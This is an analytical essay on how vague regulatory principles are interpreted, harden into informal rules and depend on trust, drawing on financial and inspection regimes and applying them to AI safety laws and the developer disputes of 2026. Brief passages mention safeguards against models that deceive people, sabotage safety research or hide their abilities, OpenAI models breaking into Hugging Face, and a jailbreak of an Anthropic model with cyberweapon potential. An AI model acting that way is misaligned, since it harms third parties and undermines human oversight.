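But inspectors can agree with each other and still be wrong. American inspectors followed staff on their medicine rounds and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more, while Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors on their first visits. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also suspected that inspectors in different Australian states read the standards differently. They concede that all the studies were small and flawed, and that their main claim could be wrong. The results are still good evidence that people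 can apply a vague standard consistently after enough training and discussion, but weaker evidence that vague standards are generally applied more consistently than detailed ones.

### The outsiders on London's junior market

A community can also form without a government inspectorate. The London Stock Exchange opened the Alternative Investment Market (AIM) in 1995 for small, growing companies. AIM's rules were less prescriptive than the main market's, and the Exchange relied heavily on nominated advisers, or "Nomads". Every company had to appoint a Nomad before joining and keep one while it remained on the market. The Nomad judged whether the company was suitable for AIM and advised it on what broad rules meant, such as the requirement for "appropriate" corporate governance.

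Nomads, companies and Exchange staff dealt with one another constantly, and Black reports that they all spoke of an "AIM community". Its members knew of expectations that were not in the rulebook. For example, the rules set no minimum proportion of a company's shares that the public must be able to buy, but the Exchange expected at least 10 per cent.

From 2002 the Exchange recruited companies abroad, starting in countries such as Australia and Canada. By 2007 non-British businesses made up about half of the market's total value (Arcot, Black and Owen 2007, *From local to global*). Black argues that outsiders upset the community's unspoken understandings, so the Exchange had to write some of them down. In 2007 it reorganised the rules into two books, one for companies and one for Nomads. It also put more resources into regulation and introduced a new system for monitoring Nomads.

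The community seems to have survived the strain. Some foreign brokers opened London offices to join it, and Arcot and colleagues concluded that the Nomad system had withstood the influx. They put the market's failure rate at less than 3 per cent in the previous four years. But the Exchange commissioned their report and Black co-wrote it, so it does not independently support her account.

Roel Campos, a member of the SEC, compared AIM to a casino and complained that 30 per cent of its new companies were gone within a year, though he later said that the press had taken his words out of context. His figure is not directly comparable with the failure rate, because companies also left for other reasons, such as moving to the main market. Some people in the market worried that Nomads cared more about bringing companies in than about looking after them later, which would give Nomads a poor reason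 to enforce a rule gently even when everyone agreed on what it meant.

### When firms write the meaning themselves

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, found a more serious problem in how employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without saying exactly what they had to do about it. Employers filled the gap with policies and complaint procedures, and courts came to defer to these as signs of compliance. If she is right, a court may accept an impressive procedure without looking closely at whether it prevents discrimination, and employers have then largely written the law that applies to them.

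Ford, writing about banks, argues that unless regulators take part "actively and skeptically" in the interpretive community, regulation meant to be shared by the state and industry becomes self-regulation. On this view, the employers Edelman studied could shape the law because nobody with enough authority and knowledge challenged them.

Ford's reply is reasonable for a regulator like the FSA, which wrote the Principles, supervised the firms and imposed the penalties. The courts had little to do with enforcement. The reply is less convincing where judges make the final decision, as they usually do in the United States. Even if an American regulator is sceptical, a judge may still decide that common industry practice is good enough.

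Firms also influence how detailed rules work in practice. American nursing-home managers liked precise inspection procedures because they could prepare for them. "Give us the rules and we'll play the game," one told Braithwaite and Braithwaite. Some homes wheeled sleeping residents into social activities because inspectors counted how many residents took part. Australian homes had less control over the result because inspectors could ask residents what they thought. This may be a better safeguard than scepticism alone, but it only works where inspectors have someone like the residents to ask.

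### Who interprets the AI laws?

An interpretive community for frontier AI might include developers' safety staff and lawyers, the outside assessors who test models, and campaign groups. Its government members would be the European Union's AI Office, the state attorneys general and New York's new office. Judges will join them when cases reach court.

Regulators and firms have few places to discuss what a vague rule means. In Europe, developers and the AI Office can at least discuss the Code of Practice. SB 53 provides nothing similar, so arguments about it have taken place largely in public. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the act a year earlier, called for a stronger version in a LinkedIn post. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also hinder the company's competitors.

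A dispute in February 2026 shows what can happen when nobody has settled the meaning of a commitment in advance. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the model's safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was applying the rating as a precaution.

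The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore SB 53. The framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It argued that the safeguards did not apply because the model lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to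 clarify the meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, so OpenAI could probably have avoided the argument over wording by adding one sentence before the release to make the second condition explicit. Instead, it published its clarification with the model, so outsiders had no chance to question that reading before the release. The Midas Project also argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rules beforehand.

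The two sides also disagreed about what the model could do, which clearer wording would not have settled. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that the company could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

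OpenAI gave the model a High cybersecurity rating without definitive evidence, but it did not apply the same caution to its uncertainty about autonomy. The autonomy tests may have been more reassuring than the cybersecurity ones, which could justify the difference. A supervisor would normally ask a firm to explain this kind of reasoning before a launch.

When Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office about the case, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. That is a sensible policy for an office that brings lawsuits, but it meant developers and critics still didn't know how the state interprets such commitments.

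Edelman's objection applies especially strongly to SB 53, because developers write their own commitments and are the first to interpret them. The FSA, by contrast, wrote its Principles itself and could challenge a firm's reading of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that the act requires very little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

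### Do they read the key words alike?

In July 2026, five months after their first dispute, the same critics and OpenAI were again at odds over what the company's categories meant. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the question was whether they had reached "Critical", the level above High. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an internally deployed model looked "awfully like" it met the framework's definition of Critical for cybersecurity, in which case the framework called for certain safeguards before development could continue. Calvin asked OpenAI through the press whether it disputed the rating, and Johnston thought the models had reached it on a plain reading of the framework.

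The act and the framework also define serious risk in different terms. SB 53 measures it in deaths, injuries and dollars, while OpenAI's cybersecurity levels describe what a model can do. The act leaves each developer to explain which abilities could lead to a catastrophe. A rival could choose different thresholds and safeguards, and both companies could call their safeguards "adequate". Developers may come to agree by copying one another's frameworks, but they still would not know whether an attorney general or a judge reads the words the same way.

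The Australian method of settling vague words would be hard to use here. An inspector could ask a resident whether she had enough privacy, but nobody can ask the future victims of a cyberattack whether a developer's precautions were adequate. The people best able to judge often work for the developers. Independent assessors could help if they had enough access and did not depend on the developers for work.

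The same wording may also come to mean different things in different jurisdictions. New York copied most of California's wording, but each state has its own attorney general and courts. Black warned of a similar problem in European financial law, where national regulators could interpret the same duty to act in customers' best interests differently. The AI Office largely avoids this problem for general-purpose models because it enforces the rules for the whole European Union. By contrast, any rules that New York's office makes will not bind California.

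## Why do broad principles turn into informal rules?

When regulators and firms agree on what a vague rule means, they may settle on something quite exact. On AIM, London's junior stock market, the unwritten expectation that the public could buy at least 10 per cent of a company's shares was in practice a bright-line rule. Black uses the term "interpretive paradox" for the way a generally worded principle can become precise when people apply it.

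Two more of her paradoxes have much the same result. The communicative paradox is that a principle written in plain language can leave firms less sure what the regulator wants, partly because officials keep explaining it. The compliance paradox is that firms free to choose their own methods often choose cautious ones, or the ones everyone else uses.

### Rules of thumb inside the regulator

A fixed interpretation of a principle saves supervisors from thinking through the same question for every firm, and it helps a large staff treat firms alike. Sometimes a regulator has deliberately decided, as a matter of policy, what a principle requires but never put that decision in the rules. In either case, Black argues, parts of the regime can become almost indistinguishable from a system of detailed rules.

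How much harm an informal rule does depends on who knows about it. AIM's small community knew about the 10 per cent rule of thumb. In a larger, less close-knit community, a firm might not learn of such a rule until a supervisor objected to its plans.

The FSA's Treating Customers Fairly initiative rested on a single Principle and covered everything from product design to complaints after a sale. Firms were supposed to work out for themselves how to treat customers fairly, but Black and colleagues report that some supervisors had very specific expectations. Firms came to see certain practices as requirements, such as asking customer focus groups about new products, or "mystery shopping", in which somebody poses as a customer to test the service. Mystery shopping became a routine part of firms' programmes even though the FSA had not mandated it. Black and colleagues learned this largely from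 talking to the industry, so it is better evidence of what firms thought supervisors wanted than of what supervisors had in mind, though the difference hardly mattered to firms deciding whether to pay for mystery shoppers.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

A firm that wanted to know what an FSA Principle meant could look at formal guidance, speeches, "Dear CEO" letters, worked examples, trade-body codes and past enforcement cases, or ask its supervisor. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints, could also order a firm to pay compensation based on the Ombudsman's own opinion of what was fair, even if the firm had satisfied the FSA.

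The FSA's handbook said that firms did not have to follow guidance and that the FSA could not discipline them merely for departing from it. According to Black and colleagues, most firms treated most of it as binding anyway. Black describes compliance officers and lawyers poring over every official's speech for hints of a change. The appeal tribunal may have added to the pressure for more guidance. Black notes early signs that the tribunal would expect the FSA to have told firms fairly precisely what to do, even where no detailed rule existed.

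Firms had some reason to be nervous. In August 2006 a thief stole a laptop containing confidential customer information from the home of an employee of Nationwide, Britain's largest building society, with more than 11 million customers. The employee reported the theft promptly but did not mention what was on the laptop, then went abroad on holiday. Nationwide did nothing for three weeks to find out what it contained. The FSA fined Nationwide £980,000 for breaching Principle 3, which requires a firm to "take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively". The fine was reduced from £1.4 million because Nationwide settled early.

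Principle 3 doesn't mention laptops or customer data. To explain what reasonable care involved, the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2007) repeatedly cited a report on information security that the regulator had published in November 2004. There the FSA had warned firms not to rely on staff signing a bulky policy once a year, and had told them to have procedures for handling incidents and to update those procedures as portable devices came to hold more data. The report was not formal guidance, and Black and colleagues complain that the FSA based its decision on Nationwide's failure to comply with it.

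The complaint is slightly overstated. The FSA found a breach of the Principle, not of the report, and three weeks of inaction would be hard to defend under any reading of "reasonable care". Nationwide's own staff had also recommended improvements. But the FSA dated the breach from 1 December 2004, within weeks of the report's publication, so a compliance officer at another firm could reasonably have concluded that the report had set a new standard and that the next report would too. Nationwide did not take the case to the tribunal, so no independent body decided whether the FSA could use the report in this way.

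(The FSA also criticised Nationwide because its internal procedures did not clearly separate mandatory requirements from guidance on best practice. Firms were making much the same complaint about the FSA.)

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined the insurer Norwich Union Life £1.26 million. Its announcement, *FSA fines Norwich Union Life £1.26m*, quoted Principle 3 and listed three other firms, including Nationwide, that the regulator had fined over information security lapses and fraud in the previous two years. A careful firm could piece together something like a code on data security from these cases.

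### Playing safe and copying others

Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, offers a more general explanation of why firms turn principles into rules themselves. In *The 'Principles' Paradox*, Schwarcz (2008) argues that a person who faces unpredictable liability will probably adopt the most conservative interpretation of a principle, especially if that person has enough money to be worth suing. The person then behaves as if bound by a rule that nobody intended to make. Black notes that Schwarcz's examples come from areas of law where judges decide what a principle means. She suspects the problem may be worse where a regulator decides, because lawyers find regulators harder to predict. Some firms also heavily blame whoever made the wrong call, which gives their lawyers a personal reason to advise caution.

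An older example is American trust law, which required trustees to invest other people's money as a prudent man would. That standard seems to leave room for judgement. In *The Puzzling Persistence of the Constrained Prudent Man Rule*, Gordon asks how it came to constrain trustees instead.

Consultants help to spread a single way of complying. The Treating Customers Fairly initiative created work for large firms such as Deloitte and PwC and for many smaller advisers. Black reports anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought the latest and most expensive compliance models. To sell one model to many clients, a consultant has to remove whatever is specific to one business and describe the rest as a general process. Consultants vary the details to compete with each other, but they keep the core familiar to reassure buyers.

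Black takes much of this account from Michael Power, who studied how risk management spread. Consultants adapted a model of internal control that an American committee, COSO, had published in the early 1990s, and promoted it until it became the standard method in companies and public bodies. Black admitted that nobody had yet done detailed research on how firms carried out Treating Customers Fairly, so she partly inferred the consultants' influence on it from their work elsewhere.

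Firms can copy one another without being careful. If most of them buy the same weak model, a regulator who compares them with one another will see nothing unusual.

### Does vagueness really make firms cautious?

Some behavioural research supports Schwarcz. Black and colleagues draw on Mark Nelson's 2003 article about accounting standards to conclude that firms worry more about getting things wrong under principles than under precise rules. Firms under principles are also less likely to attempt creative compliance, particularly when penalties are high, and may become too conservative about what the principles allow.

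According to the same research, a detailed rule can also help an auditor discourage a client's dubious accounting if the rule has no gap the client can exploit or the client doesn't know exactly what it says. A principle is less useful for this because the client can always argue about what it means.

Managers apparently seek less legal and other expert advice under principles, because they see so much room to argue about the proper interpretation. This does not fit easily with Black's account of the consultants, since Treating Customers Fairly created a good deal of work for advisers. Perhaps the firms were buying something other than expert advice, such as systems and records that would show a supervisor they had made an effort.

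The effect of precise wording may also depend on whether anyone is checking. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, designed an experiment in which people edited a document. They hypothesised that specific instructions combined with monitoring would improve compliance but harm performance and trust, while specific instructions combined with good faith would clarify the goal and strengthen people's commitment to it. An editor could comply by correcting every type of error on a list and still leave a badly written document. If the hypothesis is right, a regulator who turns a principle into a checklist and then inspects against it may get more compliance and worse results.

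Vagueness does not always make firms cautious, as several cases already described show. The American investment banks that used their own risk models chose flattering figures over conservative ones. Nationwide did too little despite having a broad duty, a recent report from its regulator and warnings from its own staff. When OpenAI found its own safety framework ambiguous, it adopted the reading that required fewer safeguards.

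Vague principles seem to widen the range of readings a firm can defend, and the likely consequences then influence which one it picks. This is consistent with Schwarcz's argument that unpredictable liability, not vague wording alone, makes firms cautious. A firm that expects a heavy penalty will lean towards a strict reading, but if nobody is likely to object, it has every reason to choose a convenient one.

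### Failure, or the way principles become usable?

Many lawyers find it normal for a vague standard to become more precise as people use it. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, called this process "rulification". He observed that people who apply standards convert them into rules "to a surprising degree" (Schauer, 2005, *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*, quoted in Coenen, 2014, *Rules Against Rulification*). They borrow rules from elsewhere, restrict their own discretion, or fill a gap with a three- or four-part test. Precise rules often become less precise as the people applying them make exceptions in hard cases, so rules and standards become more alike in use.

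Coenen explains the process with an invented theme park sign requiring riders to be "mature enough". An attendant turns away a twelve-year-old and admits an otherwise similar thirteen-year-old. If later attendants have to follow those decisions, being a teenager counts in a rider's favour. Another attendant decides that anybody who jumps the queue is too immature to ride. After enough decisions, a regular visitor could write out the rules, even though the wording of the sign hasn't changed.

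Coenen thinks lower courts can more easily add precision to a higher court's words than remove it. Adding detail to a higher court's standard only fills in what that court left blank, but a judge who loosens its precise rule has to explain an apparent contradiction. A lower court may still be able to drop details it added itself, and a regulator can likewise drop its own rules of thumb. By then, though, firms may have built systems around those rules, and the consultants who sold the systems will not want the rules dropped.

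Decision-makers may also dislike having too many options. Psychologists have found that people who face a complicated set of choices are less happy with what they choose and more likely to regret it. Peat (2019), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Interpretation of Standards*, tests whether this could explain how courts interpret words such as "fairness" and "proportionality", and why the European Court of Human Rights looks for consensus. A compliance officer who asks what other banks are doing may have the same motive.

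On this view, hardening makes a principle usable. Firms know what to do, and officials don't have to argue every case from the beginning. But the new rule brings back the faults of bright-line rules. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered when a drug-sniffing dog's reaction gives police good enough grounds to search a car. The legal test was whether there was a "fair probability" of finding drugs. Florida's highest court had turned this into a list of evidence that the police must produce, including the dog's training and certification records, its performance in the field and its handler's experience. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the list, because under it strong evidence on one item could not make up for a gap in another.

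Forbidding such lists also has drawbacks. Coenen argues that it can freeze the law and stop lower courts from trying out different rules that the Supreme Court could learn from. It may make the law look uniform when judges are deciding similar cases differently. He concludes that judges should be free to develop their own rules unless a higher court has clearly told them not to.

His argument is harder to apply to financial regulators. A court usually hears both sides and publishes its reasons, and a higher court can correct it. A supervisor's expectation about mystery shopping had none of these checks. A firm also takes a risk by ignoring an informal rule, but gets no promise of safety by following it. The trade-body guidance that the FSA confirmed was meant to avoid this problem.

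| Source of the rule | Does following it protect the firm? | Is it risky to depart from it? | What scrutiny did it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal FSA rule | Largely | Yes | Public consultation and cost-benefit analysis |
| Trade-body guidance confirmed by the FSA | Mostly, though it was not a formal safe harbour | No, if the FSA kept its promise | Under the FSA's 2006 proposals, the trade body had to show it had considered the effects on consumers and others |
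| Supervisor's rule of thumb, speech or informal report | Not reliably | In practice, yes | None |

Informal requirements introduced without consultation could be expensive for firms. The FSA gave firms until the end of March 2007 to reach the "implementing" stage of their Treating Customers Fairly programmes, although no rule required a programme at all. Black and colleagues thought the cost to the industry must be very significant and the benefit to consumers possibly very great, but the FSA had not had to compare the two, as it would have for a new rule. Firms did not learn what would happen if they missed the deadline until less than two weeks before it, when an FSA director said in a speech that they would face closer supervision, but not enforcement action for the delay itself.

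Courts occasionally overturn informal rules. In 1994 the Ontario Court of Appeal struck down a policy statement by the province's securities commission because it amounted to legislation, which the commission had no statutory authority to impose. But few firms will sue the regulator that supervises them, and consumers may never learn that an informal rule exists.

A regulator can reassure firms without turning a principle into rules. Black points out that it can make firms less likely to misread the principle, by issuing guidance, or reduce the consequences of misreading it, for example by accepting a defence of due diligence. Guidance tends to accumulate into rules. A defence leaves the principle open, but it makes cases harder to win and gives firms less idea of what to do in practice.

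### Are AI safety frameworks hardening?

California and New York require large developers to cover the same ten topics in their safety frameworks, so any two frameworks should have similar outlines. Because the statutes require this similarity, it is weak evidence that broad principles are turning into informal rules. Better evidence would come from matters the acts leave to developers, such as the level of model capability that triggers a safeguard and the tests used to detect it. If developers settled on the same thresholds and tests without being legally required to, they would be doing what British financial firms did with mystery shopping.

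The disputes of 2026 suggest that AI developers had not copied each other's standards very closely, at least for cybersecurity. OpenAI and its critics argued about what OpenAI's own "High" and "Critical" levels meant, and the critics relied mainly on the wording of its framework rather than on a standard that all developers accepted. This is evidence from one company, and other developers may have copied each other more closely.

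The American penalties also give developers little reason for the caution that Schwarcz describes. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. A state's lawsuit could do more damage to a company's reputation, and a settlement could quickly turn a broad principle into an informal rule. If California settled its case against OpenAI on terms that named particular safeguards, other developers' lawyers would study the list, even though the state had never consulted them.

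Both state acts discourage ambitious promises. Black and colleagues recount that the FSA once penalised Deutsche Bank for breaking price stabilisation rules that did not apply to the transaction, because the bank's own internal policy was to follow them. They feared that such cases would discourage firms from aiming above the minimum. The main idea of SB 53 is to hold a company to its own policy, so developers might converge on the least demanding framework that looks respectable.

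Auditors could push in the other direction once the Illinois audits begin and California's system for recognising AI auditors is in place. If a handful of firms do most of the audits, they will probably use similar checklists for all their clients, as the consultants did in London. This might raise standards at the weakest developers, but it might also keep the industry using whatever methods the auditors knew how to check in their first year.

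The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice most closely resembles the guidance that the FSA confirmed. A developer that has not signed the Code still has every duty in the AI Act and must show in some other way that it meets them. But following the Code could become the expected way to comply, because the act requires providers to evaluate their models with "state-of-the-art" methods. If most developers follow the Code, the AI Office could cite their methods as the state of the art and ask a non-signatory why it does less.

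That would resemble the FSA's use of its information security report against Nationwide, with two differences. The Code sets out its commitments in one public document, so a developer wouldn't have to piece them together from speeches. And the possible fines are large enough that a company might follow the Code closely without signing it.

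## How much must regulators and firms trust each other?

Firms often want detailed rules because they fear the regulator will punish an honest mistake. Black therefore thinks trust could solve many of the problems with principles, including their tendency to turn into informal rules. Her trust paradox is that principles can help a regulator and its firms trust each other, but cannot work unless that trust already exists. Without it, she writes, principles-based regulation "will exist only in the text of the rule books".

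Read strictly, this would stop any new regulator from using principles. Whether the problem is that bad depends on what each side has to trust the other to do.

### Who has to trust whom?

A regulator that uses principles has to trust firms to pursue the purpose of a duty when nobody is watching, and firms have to trust the regulator to react predictably and not condemn them with hindsight. In *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, a study of mine safety in New South Wales, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) add that trust involves accepting some vulnerability. A mine manager who reports a near miss may be giving the inspector evidence for a prosecution, so he will probably report it only if he expects the inspector not to use it against him.

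Black's example of hindsight is the mis-selling of personal pensions in Britain. Firms had mis-sold them for years without any action from the Securities and Investments Board, the FSA's predecessor. The Board then relied on broad requirements to know customers and recommend suitable products when it made firms review their past sales. Critics accused the Board of acting retrospectively.

The public has to rely on both regulators and firms, and its interests can differ from theirs. A regulator that stayed predictable by continuing not to act would not have helped people who had bought unsuitable pensions.

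### What principles demand of compliance staff

A regulator that trusts a firm is largely trusting its compliance department, the staff who check whether the firm obeys the law. Under principles, these staff must judge what a duty requires without a detailed rule to point to. Black's internal management paradox is that this responsibility gives a strong department more influence but overloads a weak one.

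Many compliance departments were weak. In a survey by the consultancy PwC that Black cites, 30 per cent of financial institutions said that their boards' failure to fully accept or understand compliance was a significant obstacle. More than 40 per cent said that their systems for managing operational risks, including legal and compliance risks, were much less developed than those for market or credit risks. PwC had an interest in finding weaknesses because it sold compliance advice, but these figures come from the firms' own assessments of themselves.

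Black doubts that detailed rules would help. She writes that studies of internal compliance have found that the form of the rules makes no difference to how well compliance works. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because she concedes in a footnote that the studies never discuss whether the form matters.

Black's ethical paradox can affect even a capable department. A principle encourages a firm to ask what is right, but it also leaves the firm with interpretive risk. Financial firms are used to deciding how much risk they can tolerate, and consultants such as Deloitte advised them to treat compliance the same way, by weighing its cost against the likely penalties and damage to their reputation. The FSA itself urged firms to take a "risk-based approach" to money laundering. A firm that thinks this way treats breaking the rule as an option. Black fears that staff will ask whether the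 firm can get away with something instead of whether it is right.

Responsibility can also get lost inside the firm, where lawyers and compliance staff often argue that the business "owns" the risk and that they only advise on it. Black cites the legal scholar Milton Regan's warning that this can produce a kind of moral apathy, in which nobody takes responsibility.

Firms can be just as calculating about detailed rules, and Black is unsure how much worse principles make the problem. It could be particularly awkward for AI developers, because they write their own commitments. A developer's lawyers might ask whether a safeguard would prevent a disaster, or whether anyone could prove that the safety framework had promised that safeguard.

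### Does being trusted change how managers behave?

The most direct evidence comes from the Australian nursing homes whose inspectors agreed closely about vague standards. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) examined whether managers repay an inspector's trust or abuse it, combining government inspections of 410 homes with interviews with their directors. Compliance improved after inspections in which directors believed inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

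However, inspectors intervened more in homes that seemed untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care, so some of the homes that felt trusted may have been the ones most likely to improve anyway. Braithwaite recommends starting with dialogue and trust, then moving to punishment if a firm abuses them.

*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996), a later paper from the same project, gives another reason for caution. It tested whether homes improved when directors thought the inspection process was fair. Each home had a compliance score from 0 to 31, and inspectors returned to 341 of the 410 homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The analysis controlled for the first score, so it measured change. It covered several aspects of fairness, including consistency, impartiality and respect for rights, but only the director's sense of having had some control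 over the process was significantly associated with improvement. Directors answered most of the fairness questions after the second inspection, so a good result may have made some of them remember the inspectors more kindly.

Trust also seems to improve compliance only among some people. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) distinguishes "resisters", who openly argue with inspectors, from "disengagers", who no longer care what the regulator thinks. Resisters who felt trusted complied better afterwards, but disengagers did not. The book argues that regulators often have little choice but to force disengaged managers out of the industry. If the same is true of AI, a developer that lobbies against a law and disputes its wording may be easier to win over than one that ignores it.

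In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai found that nursing home directors were somewhat more likely to comply if they thought inspectors would detect a breach. How likely or severe they expected punishment to be made no clear difference. In *‘Trust me, I’m the taxman’*, Murphy surveyed 2,301 Australian taxpayers accused of tax avoidance and concluded that threats could produce the opposite of the behaviour the authorities wanted, while trust encouraged compliance. But these taxpayers may distrust the tax office because it has pursued them.

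These studies make it plausible that trust improves compliance among managers who still care what the regulator thinks, but they are much weaker evidence about companies worth billions of dollars. A nursing-home director met the inspectors in person and could discuss every rating with them, whereas an AI developer's safety staff may have little say over a launch that its executives want.

### When trust becomes capture

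Mine inspectors in New South Wales once trusted companies far too much, giving advice and hardly ever prosecuting. At the Baryulgil asbestos mine, they routinely warned managers before inspections, which let managers clean up and disguise many of the worst breaches. Asbestos-related disease killed a number of people there. Gunningham, who studied the inspectorate in the 1980s, thought it was close to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

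In 1996 four miners at Gretley colliery drowned after they broke into old, flooded workings. The mine's operators had relied on inaccurate plans from a government agency, but the courts convicted two companies and two managers. The state government set up an investigations unit staffed mainly by former police officers, and prosecutions after a death or serious injury became common.

Gunningham and Sinclair drew on 151 interviews at 13 mine sites and also spoke to corporate managers, inspectors and union officials. The table lists the main changes they describe.

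| | Before the Gretley disaster | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions | None in seven years, despite 33 deaths in the state's coal mines | 33 successful prosecutions from 1999 to August 2008 |
| Information from mines | Managers answered questions and handed over documents voluntarily | Managers became guarded; one inspector said that 10 to 20 per cent of the time they would not talk without a lawyer |
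| Advice from inspectors | Their usual way of working | Many stopped giving it, for fear that a company would use it as a defence |
| Lessons from accidents | Fairly open discussion of causes | One company said that prosecutions delayed the lessons from deaths by more than two years |

Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that the loss of trust made safety harder to achieve, but they had no reliable statistics to show that mines became more dangerous. Managers had obvious reasons to complain about prosecutions, and a coal industry research programme partly funded the study. Still, most of the inspectors interviewed agreed that the relationship had become dysfunctional.

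There were other causes besides prosecutions. Companies complained that the government department had gone back on informal assurances about equipment, and that some inspectors had repeated private conversations in official letters. The inspectors, meanwhile, had found basic breaches at mines that had recently passed their companies' own safety audits.

A minority of inspectors kept the managers' trust throughout. They gave advice first and turned to formal action when a mine would not cooperate. One manager said his inspectors only "pull out the big guns if you are recalcitrant". So managers can trust an inspector who is willing to punish, at least if they can see what will lead to punishment.

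Sympathy for an industry does not always lead to weak enforcement. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) reports that Australian nursing-home inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry had less tough attitudes to enforcement. Inspectors who hoped for a job in the industry were more likely to identify with it or sympathise with its problems. But these attitudes explained little about how tough the inspectors were in practice. The tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency, which could gradually make it softer even if nobody changed their mind.

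Ford's call for scepticism towards industry is compatible with the trust those few mine inspectors earned. A sceptical regulator can assume a manager is honest and still check the figures, because honest managers can be wrong.

### What governments take on trust from AI developers

SB 53 relies heavily on trust in developers, because each one writes its own safety framework, can revise it, and assesses its own models. A Biden-era executive order had required developers to share safety test results with the federal government, but President Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office in 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*).

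In June 2026 Trump signed his own executive order. It lets companies give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Participation is officially voluntary, so the government formally depends on developers' willingness to show it their most dangerous models.

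How a developer changes its own framework is one test of whether it deserves this reliance. It would be reassuring if a company tightened its framework after a model proved more capable than expected, and worrying if it loosened the framework just before a launch that the old version would have delayed. SB 53 makes such changes easier to spot because it requires large developers to publish any material change.

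OpenAI's record on this test was mixed with GPT-5.3-Codex, because the company rated the model cautiously but did not take the same care when interpreting its own framework.

### The order to withdraw two models

Developers also have reasons to distrust the government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access, including that of its own employees, to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

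The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let the Department impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, at once and without public consultation. He finds this plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an "export", because the controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers. Another difficulty, raised in an essay for the Harvard Law Review, is that in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

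David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known about these before the release, and that other companies' public models had them too.

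If Sacks is right, the government did roughly what Braithwaite recommends, since it asked first and used force only when the company refused. If Anthropic is right, officials punished it for something they had already tolerated, which is the kind of judgment in hindsight that firms fear. The Department could act before any independent body had decided which account was correct.

The circumstances made it harder to believe that officials were neutral. The government had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports a critic's suspicion that the order had more to do with the government's feud with Anthropic than with safety.

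Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models if there were protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026.

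By then the government had also pressured OpenAI. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want this to become "the long-term default".

### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

The executive order forbids officials to turn the review into mandatory licensing, but critics thought officials had done so within weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the programme is in practice an involuntary preapproval regime. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* sees the order as continuing the administration's preference for broad executive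 discretion.

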